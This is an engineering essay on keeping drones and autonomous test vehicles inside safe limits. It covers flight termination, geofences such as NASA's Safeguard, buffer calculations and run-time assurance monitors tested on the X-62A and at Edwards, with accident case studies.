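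The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and reached the drone because the drone was flying so high. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* reported its altitude as 41,000 feet (12,500 meters). At that height an aircraft can receive a ground transmitter up to about 460 kilometers away if nothing blocks the path, compared with around 130 kilometers at 1,000 meters. The manufacturer told Norris, an aviation reporter, that the transmitter was more than 250 kilometers away. The accident board found that the drone had flown so high that it lost the signal from its own base and picked up the next strongest, according to AP (1999).

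The people involved had broken no frequency rules. FlightGlobal explained that ranges had to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and the two bases were in different areas. An Air Force officer told AP that nobody was to blame and that the signal system was no longer in use. Flight procedures for the Global Hawk also changed.

None of the usual protections would have caught this error. Requiring an arm command first does not help when both commands arrive, and a second receiver would have picked up the same signal as the first. Coordinating frequencies over the whole distance at which the drone can receive a transmitter's signal helps, as does sending a coded message that only one vehicle will accept. Standard 319 still includes receivers that respond to combinations of audio tones, so coordination remains important.

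Because the range had been cleared, the $45 million Global Hawk hit nobody when it crashed. This is why ranges can treat a false termination mainly as the owner's loss, and the Range Commanders Council requires the owner to formally accept the risk where a single failure could cause one. The reasoning is weaker when people are nearby. When the Global Hawk rolled over and dived, a piloted F-16 was following it, and a drone crossing ordinary airspace between two ranges may be above people when a stray command arrives.

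Some designs accept more false terminations to avoid missed ones. A fail-safe ends the flight if the receiver loses power, or loses its signal for a set time. This would have brought the Hellcat down, but it would also end a healthy flight during a long enough radio fade. To limit such false terminations, a designer can connect two receivers so that neither fail-safe acts until both have detected a problem. The Council warns that some faults can prevent the equipment from detecting a lost link, so the fail-safe never acts.

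### Letting onboard software decide

In autonomous termination, an onboard computer decides whether to end the flight, and no person sends the command. It calculates the vehicle's position and speed and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks any of the boundaries or rules fixed before launch. The computer is separate from any software that chooses routes or targets.

The main reason for the change is distance. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025), an article about missile tests in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, reports that ground radio links become unreliable beyond the radio horizon, typically 40 to 60 kilometers away. Relay aircraft can extend the link but need crews and fuel. Relaying through a geostationary satellite adds at least a quarter of a second, which is a small part of a 5-second delay but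 matters more for a very fast missile.

Space launch adopted autonomous flight termination first. NASA flew a test unit on a small research rocket in 2006, and a SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first launch with an autonomous system in February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*. In the magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, the general in charge of the Florida launch range estimated that a launch needs about 16 supporting range systems with commanded termination and about five with autonomous termination. Space Launch Delta 30, the Space Force unit at Vandenberg in California, lists a memo that required space launch users in California and Florida to switch to autonomous systems by October 1, 2025.

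Missile programs have been slower to adopt the technology. In December 2025, Agte and colleagues wrote that it had not yet moved from NASA and the Space Force to the other services. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a trial the same team ran on September 13, 2025. They put a termination unit meant for missiles on a crewed NASA aircraft, which deliberately crossed stored boundaries. The unit issued termination commands after the crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite navigation. It also switched itself off when the aircraft passed a planned gate, as programmed.

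Agte and colleagues call the result "an absolute success", but they helped develop the system, and the evidence comes from one flight. The results don't include the number of boundary crossings, and ten without a failure would show a reliability of only 74% by the formula above. The commands had no engine to cut, so the flight tested detection and decision but not engine cutoff. It was still a sensible way to find early faults, because the team could land the aircraft and try again.

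Onboard termination removes the need for a radio command but depends on position data and stored boundaries. The Range Commanders Council therefore requires at least two independent sources of position and a check that the data loaded correctly. That check can detect a damaged file but not a coordinate that someone entered incorrectly. The Council also requires specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system can replace a commanded one. An autonomous system may instead supplement a commanded one, which seems the better choice for early flights of an unfamiliar drone over a range with good radio coverage.

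A unit that takes no commands is unaffected by a dead radio link or another range's transmitter, so in the past accidents a working one could have stopped the Hellcat and would not have responded to the signal from Nellis. It would not necessarily have protected the Chancellorsville, because the boundary is stored before the flight and would have stayed fixed while the ship moved. Someone would have had to clear a fixed area large enough for the ship's movements or send the ship's position to the drone, which would again require a radio link.

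The unit in the 2025 trial was set to end the flight after a prolonged loss of satellite navigation. On a range that jams navigation to see how drones cope, such a unit would destroy any drone that lost the signal for long enough, even one that was coping well. The range would need a command link on a frequency it doesn't jam, as well as its own tracking.

Command links for flight termination may become harder to find. According to Defense Daily, Space Force ranges will support commanded termination only for existing test programs, and only until October 1, 2030. After that, a program that needs it must bring its own equipment. The restriction applies to the launch ranges in Florida and California, so inland drone ranges can keep using an officer with a transmitter for as long as they maintain the equipment.

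## Geofences and independent boundary monitors

A flight termination system can act when an officer commands it or when the vehicle crosses a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates. A keep-in fence marks the area that the range has cleared, which the vehicle must not leave. A keep-out fence surrounds a place that the vehicle must not enter, such as the control station or a guard post whose staff can't leave.

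A geofence limits only where the vehicle goes. An armed drone could stay inside its fence and fire a rocket across it, so the range also needs limits on where the weapon may attack.

### Fences inside the autopilot

Many commercial drones have a geofence built into the autopilot. It runs on the same processor as the flight software and uses the same position data, so it is cheap and adds no weight. Stevens and Atkins point out in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* that this kind of geofence fails if any part of the autopilot fails.

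On August 2, 2010, a Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter stopped responding to commands during testing and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues cite the flight to show why they treat a failed geofence as potentially catastrophic.

A geofence that shares a computer with the autopilot can allow far more fly-aways than an independent one, as a rough calculation shows. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Estonia's transport administration, lists three events that must happen in sequence for a drone to fly away: the operators lose control, the drone does not crash inside the cleared area, and the containment measures fail. If operators lose control once in 100 flight hours, half of those drones keep flying,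 and an independent fence fails 1 time in 100, there is one fly-away in 20,000 hours. If the fence instead runs inside the autopilot, and a fifth of the losses of control come from autopilot faults that also disable the fence, the rate rises to about one in 1,000 hours, however well the fence works the rest of the time.

An independent monitor has its own processor, power and position source, so it can keep working when the autopilot fails. It also needs its own way to end the flight, because a failed autopilot can't act on a warning. In 2016, Stevens and Atkins knew of no available geofence that was separate from the autopilot. The fence in ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot, acted only after the drone had crossed the boundary. On multi-rotor drones, a pilot could override the command to return, and the fence then moved outward in steps of 20 meters, up to 100 meters, before triggering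 a landing. A range relying on that fence would have had to clear at least 100 extra meters beyond the boundary.

### How Safeguard works

NASA's Langley Research Center built an independent monitor called Safeguard, and Dill, Young and Hayhurst described the first version in *Safeguard* (2016). Before takeoff, the operator loads the corner coordinates of one keep-in area and any number of keep-out areas, along with figures that describe how the drone flies and falls, such as its mass and drag. During flight, Safeguard needs no data from the drone and works out its position from its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter.

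Safeguard uses three boundaries for each area:

- The hard boundary is the edge that the drone must never cross. It stays fixed during the flight.
- The terminate boundary lies inside the hard boundary of a keep-in area, at the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power.
- The warning boundary lies farther in. Its distance from the edge is the terminate distance multiplied by a number above 1 that the operator chooses.

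If the drone could travel 20 meters after losing power and the operator chose a factor of 1.5, the warning would come 30 meters from the edge. Safeguard keeps recalculating both distances, so they grow as the drone speeds up.

A warning normally goes to the autopilot, which can turn the drone around. The termination signal goes to a separate device, which can cut a battery cable on an electric drone or choke the fuel line on a gas-powered one.

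Both outputs start in the "violation" state, and Safeguard clears them only when there is enough evidence that the drone is inside its limits. This prevents a takeoff with a monitor that is not working. The version that NASA tested for a planned drone competition also ended the flight if either of its two satellite position sources failed, if the two disagreed too much, or if the drone flew above its altitude limit (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020, *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*).

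The 2016 team proposed using Safeguard as a "virtual Range Safety Officer" for drones that fly out of sight. It can do only part of the officer's job, because it applies rules that people set before the flight and cannot detect any other danger. Monitors that check more than position also use a simple program to limit a complex one.

### What NASA proved about the boundary check

The software's main task is to determine whether a point lies inside a polygon. Safeguard uses two methods. Ray casting draws a line from the drone's position to a distant point and counts how many sides of the polygon it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The other method follows the boundary and counts how many times it winds around the drone, which is zero if the drone is outside.

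These methods can produce wrong answers in unusual cases, such as when a line passes exactly through a corner. NASA's engineers therefore used formal verification, in which a computer program checks a mathematical proof that an algorithm does what its specification requires. They wrote formal specifications for the main functions and proved many of the smaller functions inside them correct, including the one that decides whether a line crosses a side.

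Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover the whole ray-casting method and that they assume numbers of unlimited precision, while a real processor rounds. To check the actual code, the team compared it with the specification on 500 polygons, using 200 points for each. Where the two disagreed, the team checked that the point lay very close to an edge. Disagreements that close to an edge should matter little if the buffer is many meters wide.

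NASA wrote in its notice to potential manufacturers, *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2022), that the design "has been formally verified to guarantee detection of possible perimeter violations." The proofs support a narrower claim about the geometry. They do not cover the position data, the stored coordinates or the hardware, and several hardware parts in the early prototype were commercial products with no reliability estimates.

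### Flight tests

*Safeguard* (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of the boundary monitor of that name on the Langley campus. In one series, the drone repeatedly crossed the boundary while the monitor, which was not connected to any other system on board, recorded what it would have done. The team found no false alarms or missed detections, but did not report the number of crossings.

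In another test, a drone flew along a road at 8 meters per second, 30 meters above the ground, on a flight plan that deliberately led into a keep-out area. Each warning made the drone stop and back away. The autopilot then resumed the plan, and Safeguard turned the drone back twice more. A fence can therefore stop a vehicle repeatedly while its software keeps following the same plan. A range testing an autonomous vehicle might want to end the test after a set number of warnings.

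The team then repeated the flight with the autopilot set to ignore the warning. Safeguard sent the termination signal at the right point, and the drone landed short of the keep-out area. Landing spared the aircraft but required a drone that could still land under control.

The later tests, for the planned competition, came closer to a real termination. Geuther and colleagues reported 48 flights totaling four hours. In eight of these flights, Safeguard sent a signal that only lit a lamp or cut a wire unconnected to the drone. In two more, a small explosive cutter severed the motor's power wire.

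One of those two terminations was unplanned. The team meant to fly a search pattern and then steer the drone toward the boundary. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone suddenly climbed, entered its emergency landing routine and drifted downwind without holding its position. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but Safeguard cut the power before he succeeded, and the drone fell inside the boundary. This is better evidence than the planned tests because the hazard was not staged and came from the drone's own emergency routine. However, ten correct signals are too few to demonstrate high reliability.

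In the tests, both drones traveled farther as they fell than the roughly 12 meters predicted by a calculation that left out wind and air resistance. One overshot by 6.1 meters and the other by 3.1 meters. Wind and lift from propellers that were still slowing down probably explain most of the difference. The team added a fixed 10-meter buffer for the competition, enough for a 15-knot wind at the maximum speed and height it planned to allow.

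### How much room the buffers take

Faster drones need far larger buffers. Suppose a drone flies level at 30 meters per second, 120 meters above the ground, straight toward the edge of a fenced area. The termination system takes 2 seconds to detect the problem and cut the power, less than the 5 seconds assumed earlier for commanded termination because nobody has to decide. The drone then falls for √(2 × 120 ÷ 9.81) = 4.95 seconds while still moving forward.

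A good fence also leaves room for the autopilot to turn away first. The turn begins after a 2-second delay. With the wings banked at 30 degrees, the turn's radius is speed² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°), or 159 meters at 30 meters per second. The drone moves that far toward the edge during the turn before it is flying parallel to the edge.

| Part of the buffer | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before power is cut | 30 m/s × 2 s | 60 m |
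| Fall | 30 m/s × 4.95 s | 148 m |
| **Terminate boundary to edge** | | **208 m** |
| Delay before the turn | 30 m/s × 2 s | 60 m |
| Turn | 30² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°) | 159 m |
| **Warning boundary to terminate boundary** | | **219 m** |

The warning therefore has to come 427 meters from the edge. In an area 1 kilometer wide, the buffers on the two sides take up 854 meters and leave 146 meters of free flight, which the drone crosses in 5 seconds. If the area is square, only about 2% of it is free of warnings. The drone could not reverse course without triggering a warning, because a U-turn at this bank angle is 318 meters wide.

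Slowing down helps most. At 15 meters per second, the free strip widens to 652 meters, while halving the altitude at the original speed widens it only to about 233 meters. At about 34 meters per second, the warning lines meet in the middle. Keep-out areas need the same buffers, so a drone flying at 30 meters per second can pass between two of them without a warning only if they are more than 854 meters apart.

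The calculation leaves out air resistance, which would shorten the distance a fast drone travels as it falls, and wind, which could lengthen it. A wind of 10 meters per second would add about 50 meters on each side and leave a free strip of 46 meters. A drone that glided 10 meters forward for every meter of descent would travel 1,200 meters from this height, which is more than the width of the area.

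### Where the technology stands in 2025 and 2026

This kind of calculation is now routine for civil drones in Europe. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, online in July 2026, tells applicants to supply technical details such as a fixed-wing drone's turn radius and glide ratio, or a descent calculation for a multi-rotor. In Germany, dipul's *Volume planner instructions* explain an official online tool that computes the three zones applicants must define for the riskier kinds of flight. These zones match the free strip, the turning zone and the falling zone in the example. FOCA's *How to apply for an OAT based on SORA* (2025), Swiss guidance that took effect in July 2025, also covers containment and the space needed for an emergency maneuver.

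Independent monitors have advanced more slowly. In a 2024 notice, NASA was still looking for companies to license Safeguard and offered no funding. Replies were due by April 23, 2025. NASA wrote in its 2022 notice that Safeguard substantially outperforms embedded fences, but neither the 2017 nor the 2020 tests compared the two. A range that wants an independent fence for a small drone in 2026 may therefore have to do much of the testing itself. The same idea is reaching weapons tests, as in the September 2025 trial of a missile termination unit on a crewed aircraft.

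### The drone that left Fort Huachuca

On January 31, 2017, soldiers training at Fort Huachuca in Arizona launched a 450-pound (204-kilogram) Shadow surveillance drone, which soon lost its link to the ground crew. A hiker found it on February 9 in a tree west of Denver, missing a wing. It had flown about 630 miles (1,010 kilometers), according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*.

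The Shadow's operators could steer it only within the 77-mile range of its control link, but the Associated Press (2017) reported that the drone could fly for eight or nine hours. The Army searched near the base, found nothing and concluded the drone had probably broken up there, but it was crossing New Mexico at an altitude of at least 12,000 feet. A fence that depends on the operators noticing a departure would not have helped, because they believed the flight was over.

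The cause remains unclear. The Shadow's software can return the drone to its launch point after a lost link. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for uncrewed systems, thought this routine might have failed and suggested that the drone had kept flying on its last heading. That does not quite fit the radar track, which shows a sharp turn north after the drone entered New Mexico. The Army was still investigating at the time and does not appear to have published its findings.

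*Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues at NASA, uses the flight as its example of a failure to contain a drone. An independent monitor with a working position source could have ended the flight at the edge of the training area, with or without a radio link. The Army would have lost a $1.5 million drone in the desert, but the drone would not have flown uncontrolled through civil airspace for hours.

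### When the position or the boundary is wrong

An independent monitor can still share a weakness with the autopilot if both rely on satellite navigation. Buildings and trees can block or reflect the signals, and interference can drown them out. A second satellite receiver protects against the first one breaking, but both may go wrong when the signals are poor. Safeguard's designers therefore allowed for a second position source and tested with a network of ground transmitters that works without satellites. A range can install such transmitters around its test area more easily than a delivery company can install them across a whole region.

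Small details of installation affect position error. Geuther and colleagues moved Safeguard's antennas from a tray under the drone to its upper deck, where they had a clear view of the sky, and reported that the error fell by "approximately 500%". An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably meant that it had been several times larger before the move. Any remaining error has to be added to the buffer on every side.

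Wrong coordinates are a harder problem because the monitor can work perfectly and still protect the wrong area. If the second decimal place of a latitude in degrees is wrong, a corner of the boundary moves by at least 1.1 kilometers, which is more than the width of the fenced area in the example. NASA's engineers regarded the boundary polygons as the stored data most vulnerable to error. They adopted data standards used for airliners, but someone still has to survey the right place and enter the right numbers.

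Old data can be as harmful as mistyped data. In an accident described by the U.S. Department of Defense, one crew handed an MQ-9 Reaper drone to another crew at an airfield without deleting the drone's stored emergency route. When the link failed, the new crew could not load its own route. The Reaper followed the old one without enough fuel to complete it and return, and crashed.

Safeguard does not clear a drone for takeoff outside its keep-in area, which would catch a fence in the wrong county but not a fence with one misplaced corner. To find that error, a range can draw the loaded coordinates on a map and have a second person compare them with the approved plan. It can also fly a drone toward each side of the fence with the termination signal connected only to a lamp, as NASA's team did before it armed the cutter, and check that the lamp responds at the mapped boundary.

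## Run-time assurance monitors

A run-time assurance monitor is simple, trusted software that checks a complex controller and takes over when the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. The limit can be a geofence, a minimum height, a maximum bank angle or a minimum distance from another aircraft. A geofence alone does not stop a drone from flying into the ground or hitting a chase aircraft inside the boundary.

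The arrangement has four parts:

- The untrusted controller flies the vehicle. On a test range it is usually the system under test, such as learned software that picks its own route.
- The monitor compares the vehicle's position, speed and attitude with limits that people set before the flight.
- The switch determines whose commands reach the autopilot or the control surfaces.
- The backup controller is a trusted program that flies one or a few safe maneuvers, such as leveling the wings and climbing.

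Engineers call this design Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that operators could try new control software while a proven version was ready to take over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the name for systems that switch completely from one controller to the other. Other systems change the untrusted controller's commands only as much as the limits require.

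A run-time assurance monitor can check many limits, while a geofence checks only position. The monitor keeps the vehicle flying under another controller, while a flight termination system ends the flight, so the team may lose a few minutes of testing instead of the aircraft. It can't replace termination because, like a return-to-base routine, it needs a working vehicle.

One such monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), entered service on US F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 meters) above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the same logic applies when an autonomous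 system is flying.

### When to switch

A vehicle can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every condition within the limits, from the safe set, which contains only the conditions from which the vehicle can stay within them. The monitor must switch to the backup controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle in the safe set.

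Suppose a drone is diving at 150 meters per second, 30 degrees below horizontal, toward an altitude floor it must stay above. Detecting the problem and switching to the backup controller takes 1 second. The controller then pulls up at 5 g. About 1 g of that offsets gravity, leaving about 4 g to curve the flight path upward.

height lost during the delay = 150 × sin 30° × 1 = 75 m

radius of the pull-up = 150² ÷ (4 × 9.81) = 573 m

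height lost during the pull-up = 573 × (1 − cos 30°) = 77 m

The drone loses about 150 meters in total before leveling out, so the monitor has to switch at least 150 meters above the floor. If it switched at 100 meters, the drone would still be within its limits at that moment but would sink about 50 meters below the floor.

The margin changes a great deal with the flight condition:

| Case | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Margin needed |
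|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 75 m | 77 m | about 150 m |
| 2-second delay | 150 m | 77 m | about 230 m |
| Pull-up at 2.5 g | 75 m | 205 m | about 280 m |
| 60-degree dive | 130 m | 287 m | about 420 m |
| 300 m/s | 150 m | 307 m | about 460 m |

A banked drone also has to roll level before it can pull up. Two seconds of rolling in the original dive would use up another 150 meters.

A team can pick one trigger height that covers the worst dive it expects. This is easy to check, but it wastes airspace in every gentler descent. The alternative is for the monitor to simulate the recovery on board, over and over, in these steps:

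1. Take the command that the untrusted controller has just issued and predict the vehicle's condition one step later.
2. Simulate the backup maneuver from that condition.
3. Accept the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a condition the vehicle can hold safely, such as a circle inside the test area.
4. Otherwise, give control to the backup controller.

The monitor passes a command only if the vehicle will still be able to recover after carrying it out. The end condition in step 3 matters because a pull-up that clears the floor may leave the drone heading for the boundary with no room to turn.

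A monitor also needs a rule for when to return control to the untrusted controller. An unlatched monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, so the same software may fly the vehicle straight back to the limit, as the drone in NASA's Safeguard test did when it resumed its plan after each warning. A latched monitor keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval. Latching seems the better default on a range because an intervention often means the software did something the team had not predicted.

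### The Watchdog at Edwards

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE), a monitor specifically for testing autonomous vehicles. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2018), people often asked the lab's engineers to "prove" that their autonomous software had no fatal flaw, which led them to rethink how to test such systems in general and to develop TACE. TACE's boundary function became GUARDIAN.

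TACE has a ground station and an onboard monitor called the Watchdog. When the aircraft exceeds a limit, the Watchdog takes control from the autonomous software and sends its own commands to the autopilot. The ground station shows the test director what is happening and can send simulated targets to the aircraft.

Engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California tried TACE on the Lynx, a small hand-launched drone (Lutz et al., 2018). They ran the Watchdog and the autonomous software on separate Raspberry Pis, which are cheap single-board computers, for the same reason that a geofence needs its own processor.

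The Watchdog enforced four kinds of limit at Edwards:

| Limit | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Leaving the fenced area or entering a no-go zone inside it |
| Proximity | Coming too close to another live aircraft |
| Lost link | Losing the radio connection |
| Aircraft limits | Exceeding what the drone may do, such as its maximum bank angle |

Before the flight, the test director sets each limit and the response to it. The drone may respond by flying to a waiting point and circling there while the director works out what happened. The director can then resume the test, repeat it under slightly different conditions or move on to the next one. TACE also requires a way for operators to control the drone directly through its ordinary control link.

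The Edwards team flew ten test scenarios, each harder than the last, with different combinations of possible violations. In one, two Lynx drones searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one drone found the vehicle, it sent the position to the other, which flew to join it. The second drone came closer to the first than the test range allowed, so both broke off tracking and flew to separate waiting points.

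The software had both drones cooperate on one target, which brought them too close together without either needing to malfunction. The response could have sent both to the same place if someone had not chosen different waiting points in advance.

A proximity limit needs a margin, just as a floor does. Two drones flying head-on at 15 meters per second would each travel 30 meters during a 2-second delay, then another 40 meters forward while making a 90-degree turn at a 30-degree bank. The distance between them would shrink by 140 meters, so a 100-meter limit would be too small here even if the Watchdog worked perfectly.

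Lutz and colleagues concluded that the flights had verified TACE at technology readiness level 6, meaning that a prototype has worked in a realistic setting. The level describes maturity and is little evidence of reliability. They did not report how often the Watchdog intervened, how close the drones came or whether there were false alarms. Several of them worked for the laboratory that built it.

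The Watchdog checks the limits using the aircraft's own telemetry and acts through the aircraft's own autopilot, so a range would still need an independent flight termination system in case either failed.

Edwards flew TACE again from February 26 to 28, 2019. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) describes TACE as software that checks the commands going to the autopilot and passes the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the autonomous software. In July 2019 the base tried it on a jet drone about 12 feet (3.7 meters) long that could reach about 250 knots (130 meters per second), according to Casem (2019). This test was part of Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory program for autonomous aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL lists TACE as the watchdog for the test aircraft of Autonomy Prime, a later Air Force program meant to evaluate autonomous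 software quickly and cheaply.

In July 2023, learned software flew a larger aircraft, the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jet, for three hours over the Eglin range in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported in *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* that the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework".

### Flight tests on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues published much more detailed results in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Their monitor, Guardrails, flew in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified for testing autonomous flight software.

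Guardrails blends the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails predicts how much margin the aircraft would have left during that turn and sets λ to e^(−β × margin), where β is a tuning constant. λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup controller has full control.

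In these tests, the team had a human pilot act as the untrusted controller and try to break the limits. Guardrails completed 14 test points in five flights, enforcing an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence and a load factor range of 0.2 to 4 g, alone or in combination. In one test the pilot flew at the fence until Guardrails had turned the aircraft parallel to it, then kept trying to roll toward the fence for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft did not cross it.

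Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but the measured load on the aircraft exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the commanded load, and the real control system overshot the command more than the simplified model predicted. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit.

Fourteen successes in a row would demonstrate a reliability of only about 81% at 95% confidence. Those successes were also against a human pilot. A learned controller might reverse its commands many times a second or approach a limit in a way no pilot would try, so tests with a learned controller are still needed.

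The X-62A flew with a further set of safety rules in April 2026, in a program called HAVE HOLIDAYS. Kohler's Air Force article, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the rules were meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user and that the program also put another company's autonomous software on the aircraft, but it gives no numbers for the rules. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, but these come from HAVE HEAT, a parallel program about steering the aircraft by infrared sensor, so they are not evidence that the rules work.

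### Overriding a learned controller or correcting its inputs

A monitor that keeps overriding a learned controller may disrupt behavior that was keeping the vehicle safe. Zongo and Wei (2026) tested this in simulation in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. About 65 delivery drones per run followed crossing and merging routes, and a learned controller kept them apart by speeding up, slowing down or holding speed. The controller had trained with accurate satellite navigation, but the simulation corrupted the drones' reported positions by up to 60 meters along each axis, in whatever way best hid a coming collision.

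Zongo and Wei compared two safeguards. Both first estimated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the bad data. One then overrode any speed command that broke a safety rule in that situation, while the other gave the estimate to the learned controller as its input.

Overriding the commands brought no measurable improvement. Correcting the inputs cut near-collisions, in which two drones came within 100 meters of each other, from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02. With good navigation data, however, the correction raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. Each condition had 100 runs, so this was an increase from about two near-collisions to eight, too few to measure the increase precisely.

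Zongo and Wei think the override failed because its rule looked only one second ahead, while the learned controller had been trained to resolve conflicts over many steps. The rule also had only three coarse speed commands and no separate escape maneuver. The result is therefore weak evidence against a Simplex monitor, which hands the vehicle to a backup controller that can finish the recovery.

Correcting the inputs suits a delivery company better than a test range. It leaves the untrusted controller in command, so the safety of the flight still depends on software that the range cannot show to be safe. It also prevents the range from testing how the software copes with bad data. Overriding commands at least offers a guarantee that does not rely on the learned controller, as Zongo and Wei acknowledge.

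Other researchers are trying to detect trouble before the vehicle nears a limit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a watchdog for neural networks that control spacecraft. Engineers use simulations to learn how activity inside the network relates to its performance, and the watchdog flags conditions in which the network is predicted to perform badly or has not been validated. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes a monitor that warns test pilots of an impending safety violation, with alerts calibrated statistically on simulated flights.

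Both methods could provide earlier warnings than a fixed limit, but they depend on how closely the simulations match the real vehicle. Test pilots fly an aircraft to its limits partly because nobody knows exactly how it behaves there, so the simulations are likely to be least accurate near those limits, where warnings matter most.

### Needless and late interventions

A monitor must intervene early enough to leave room for recovery, but one that intervenes too early will sometimes interrupt a flight that was in no danger. The designers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about needless interventions that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

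To find out which interventions count as nuisances, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the researchers decided that an Auto GCAS intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground.

For the diving drone, 1.5 seconds adds another 112 meters of height. The monitor could intervene anywhere between about 150 and 260 meters above the floor without acting too late, or so early that it is a nuisance. Errors in altitude, speed and the predicted pull-up all have to fit within that band.

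False alarms add up quickly because a monitor checks so often. At 10 checks a second, it makes 36,000 checks per flight hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 checks would cause 3.6 needless interventions an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate needless interventions if the errors were independent, but it would add 0.2 seconds to the delay, during which the drone would lose another 15 meters.

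More caution does not always improve safety. In Zongo and Wei's simulation, the override at its most cautious setting changed nearly every command when the navigation data were good, but near-collisions did not fall. Guardrails also intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, a behavior Singletary and colleagues want to improve.

A range has more freedom in setting the floor than an air force that must persuade pilots to accept the system. A team can set the floor several kilometers above the ground, as in the X-62A tests, so that a late intervention spoils a test point without destroying the aircraft. It can then lower the floor as it learns how much height recovery takes.

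### Limits nobody wrote down

A monitor enforces only the limits written into it. Guardrails had no limits on the aircraft's pitch or angle of attack, and the X-62A lost speed rapidly during some of the tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding those limits. A pilot who could take over was on board when the team found this gap.

Limits on a vehicle's motion also fail to catch errors in its mission commands. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations in which vehicle-level checks were not enough to keep a car on its mission when higher-level software issued faulty commands. The remedy was to add a monitor that checked the mission commands.

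For an armed drone, a mission-level check could reject any target whose coordinates lie outside an approved box, but it would not stop the drone from picking the wrong truck inside the box. To prevent that, engineers would need a trusted way to tell the trucks apart, which is the task the untrusted software is meant to do.

Limits can also conflict. If a drone is about to hit the ground and cross the boundary at the same time, a monitor that handles the more urgent danger first may pull up and leave the permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which one system considers all the limits together and picks a maneuver that satisfies them, but it takes more time and money to develop. Guardrails handled an altitude floor and a geofence together on the X-62A.

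The monitor also depends on accurate sensors. A barometer setting off by 10 hectopascals would shift the measured altitude by about 80 meters, more than half of the 150-meter margin. A radar altimeter, which measures height directly, would reveal the error close to the ground.

Designers also have to choose what happens when a sensor fails. Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a pull-up based on bad data could kill a pilot who was in no danger. The competition version of NASA's Safeguard instead ended the flight when its position sources disagreed. Ending the flight makes sense for an uncrewed drone over cleared ground, but not for an aircraft with a safety pilot on board.

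### What engineers can verify

The main argument for a monitor is that engineers can verify a small program but have no practical way to verify a large neural network. The monitor needs a list of limits, a model of how the vehicle moves and a backup maneuver, all of which engineers can examine.

The backup controller can be much less capable than the software it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to Simplex. A drone's learned controller may have to search for vehicles and cooperate with other drones, but its backup only has to climb and circle until someone decides what to do next.

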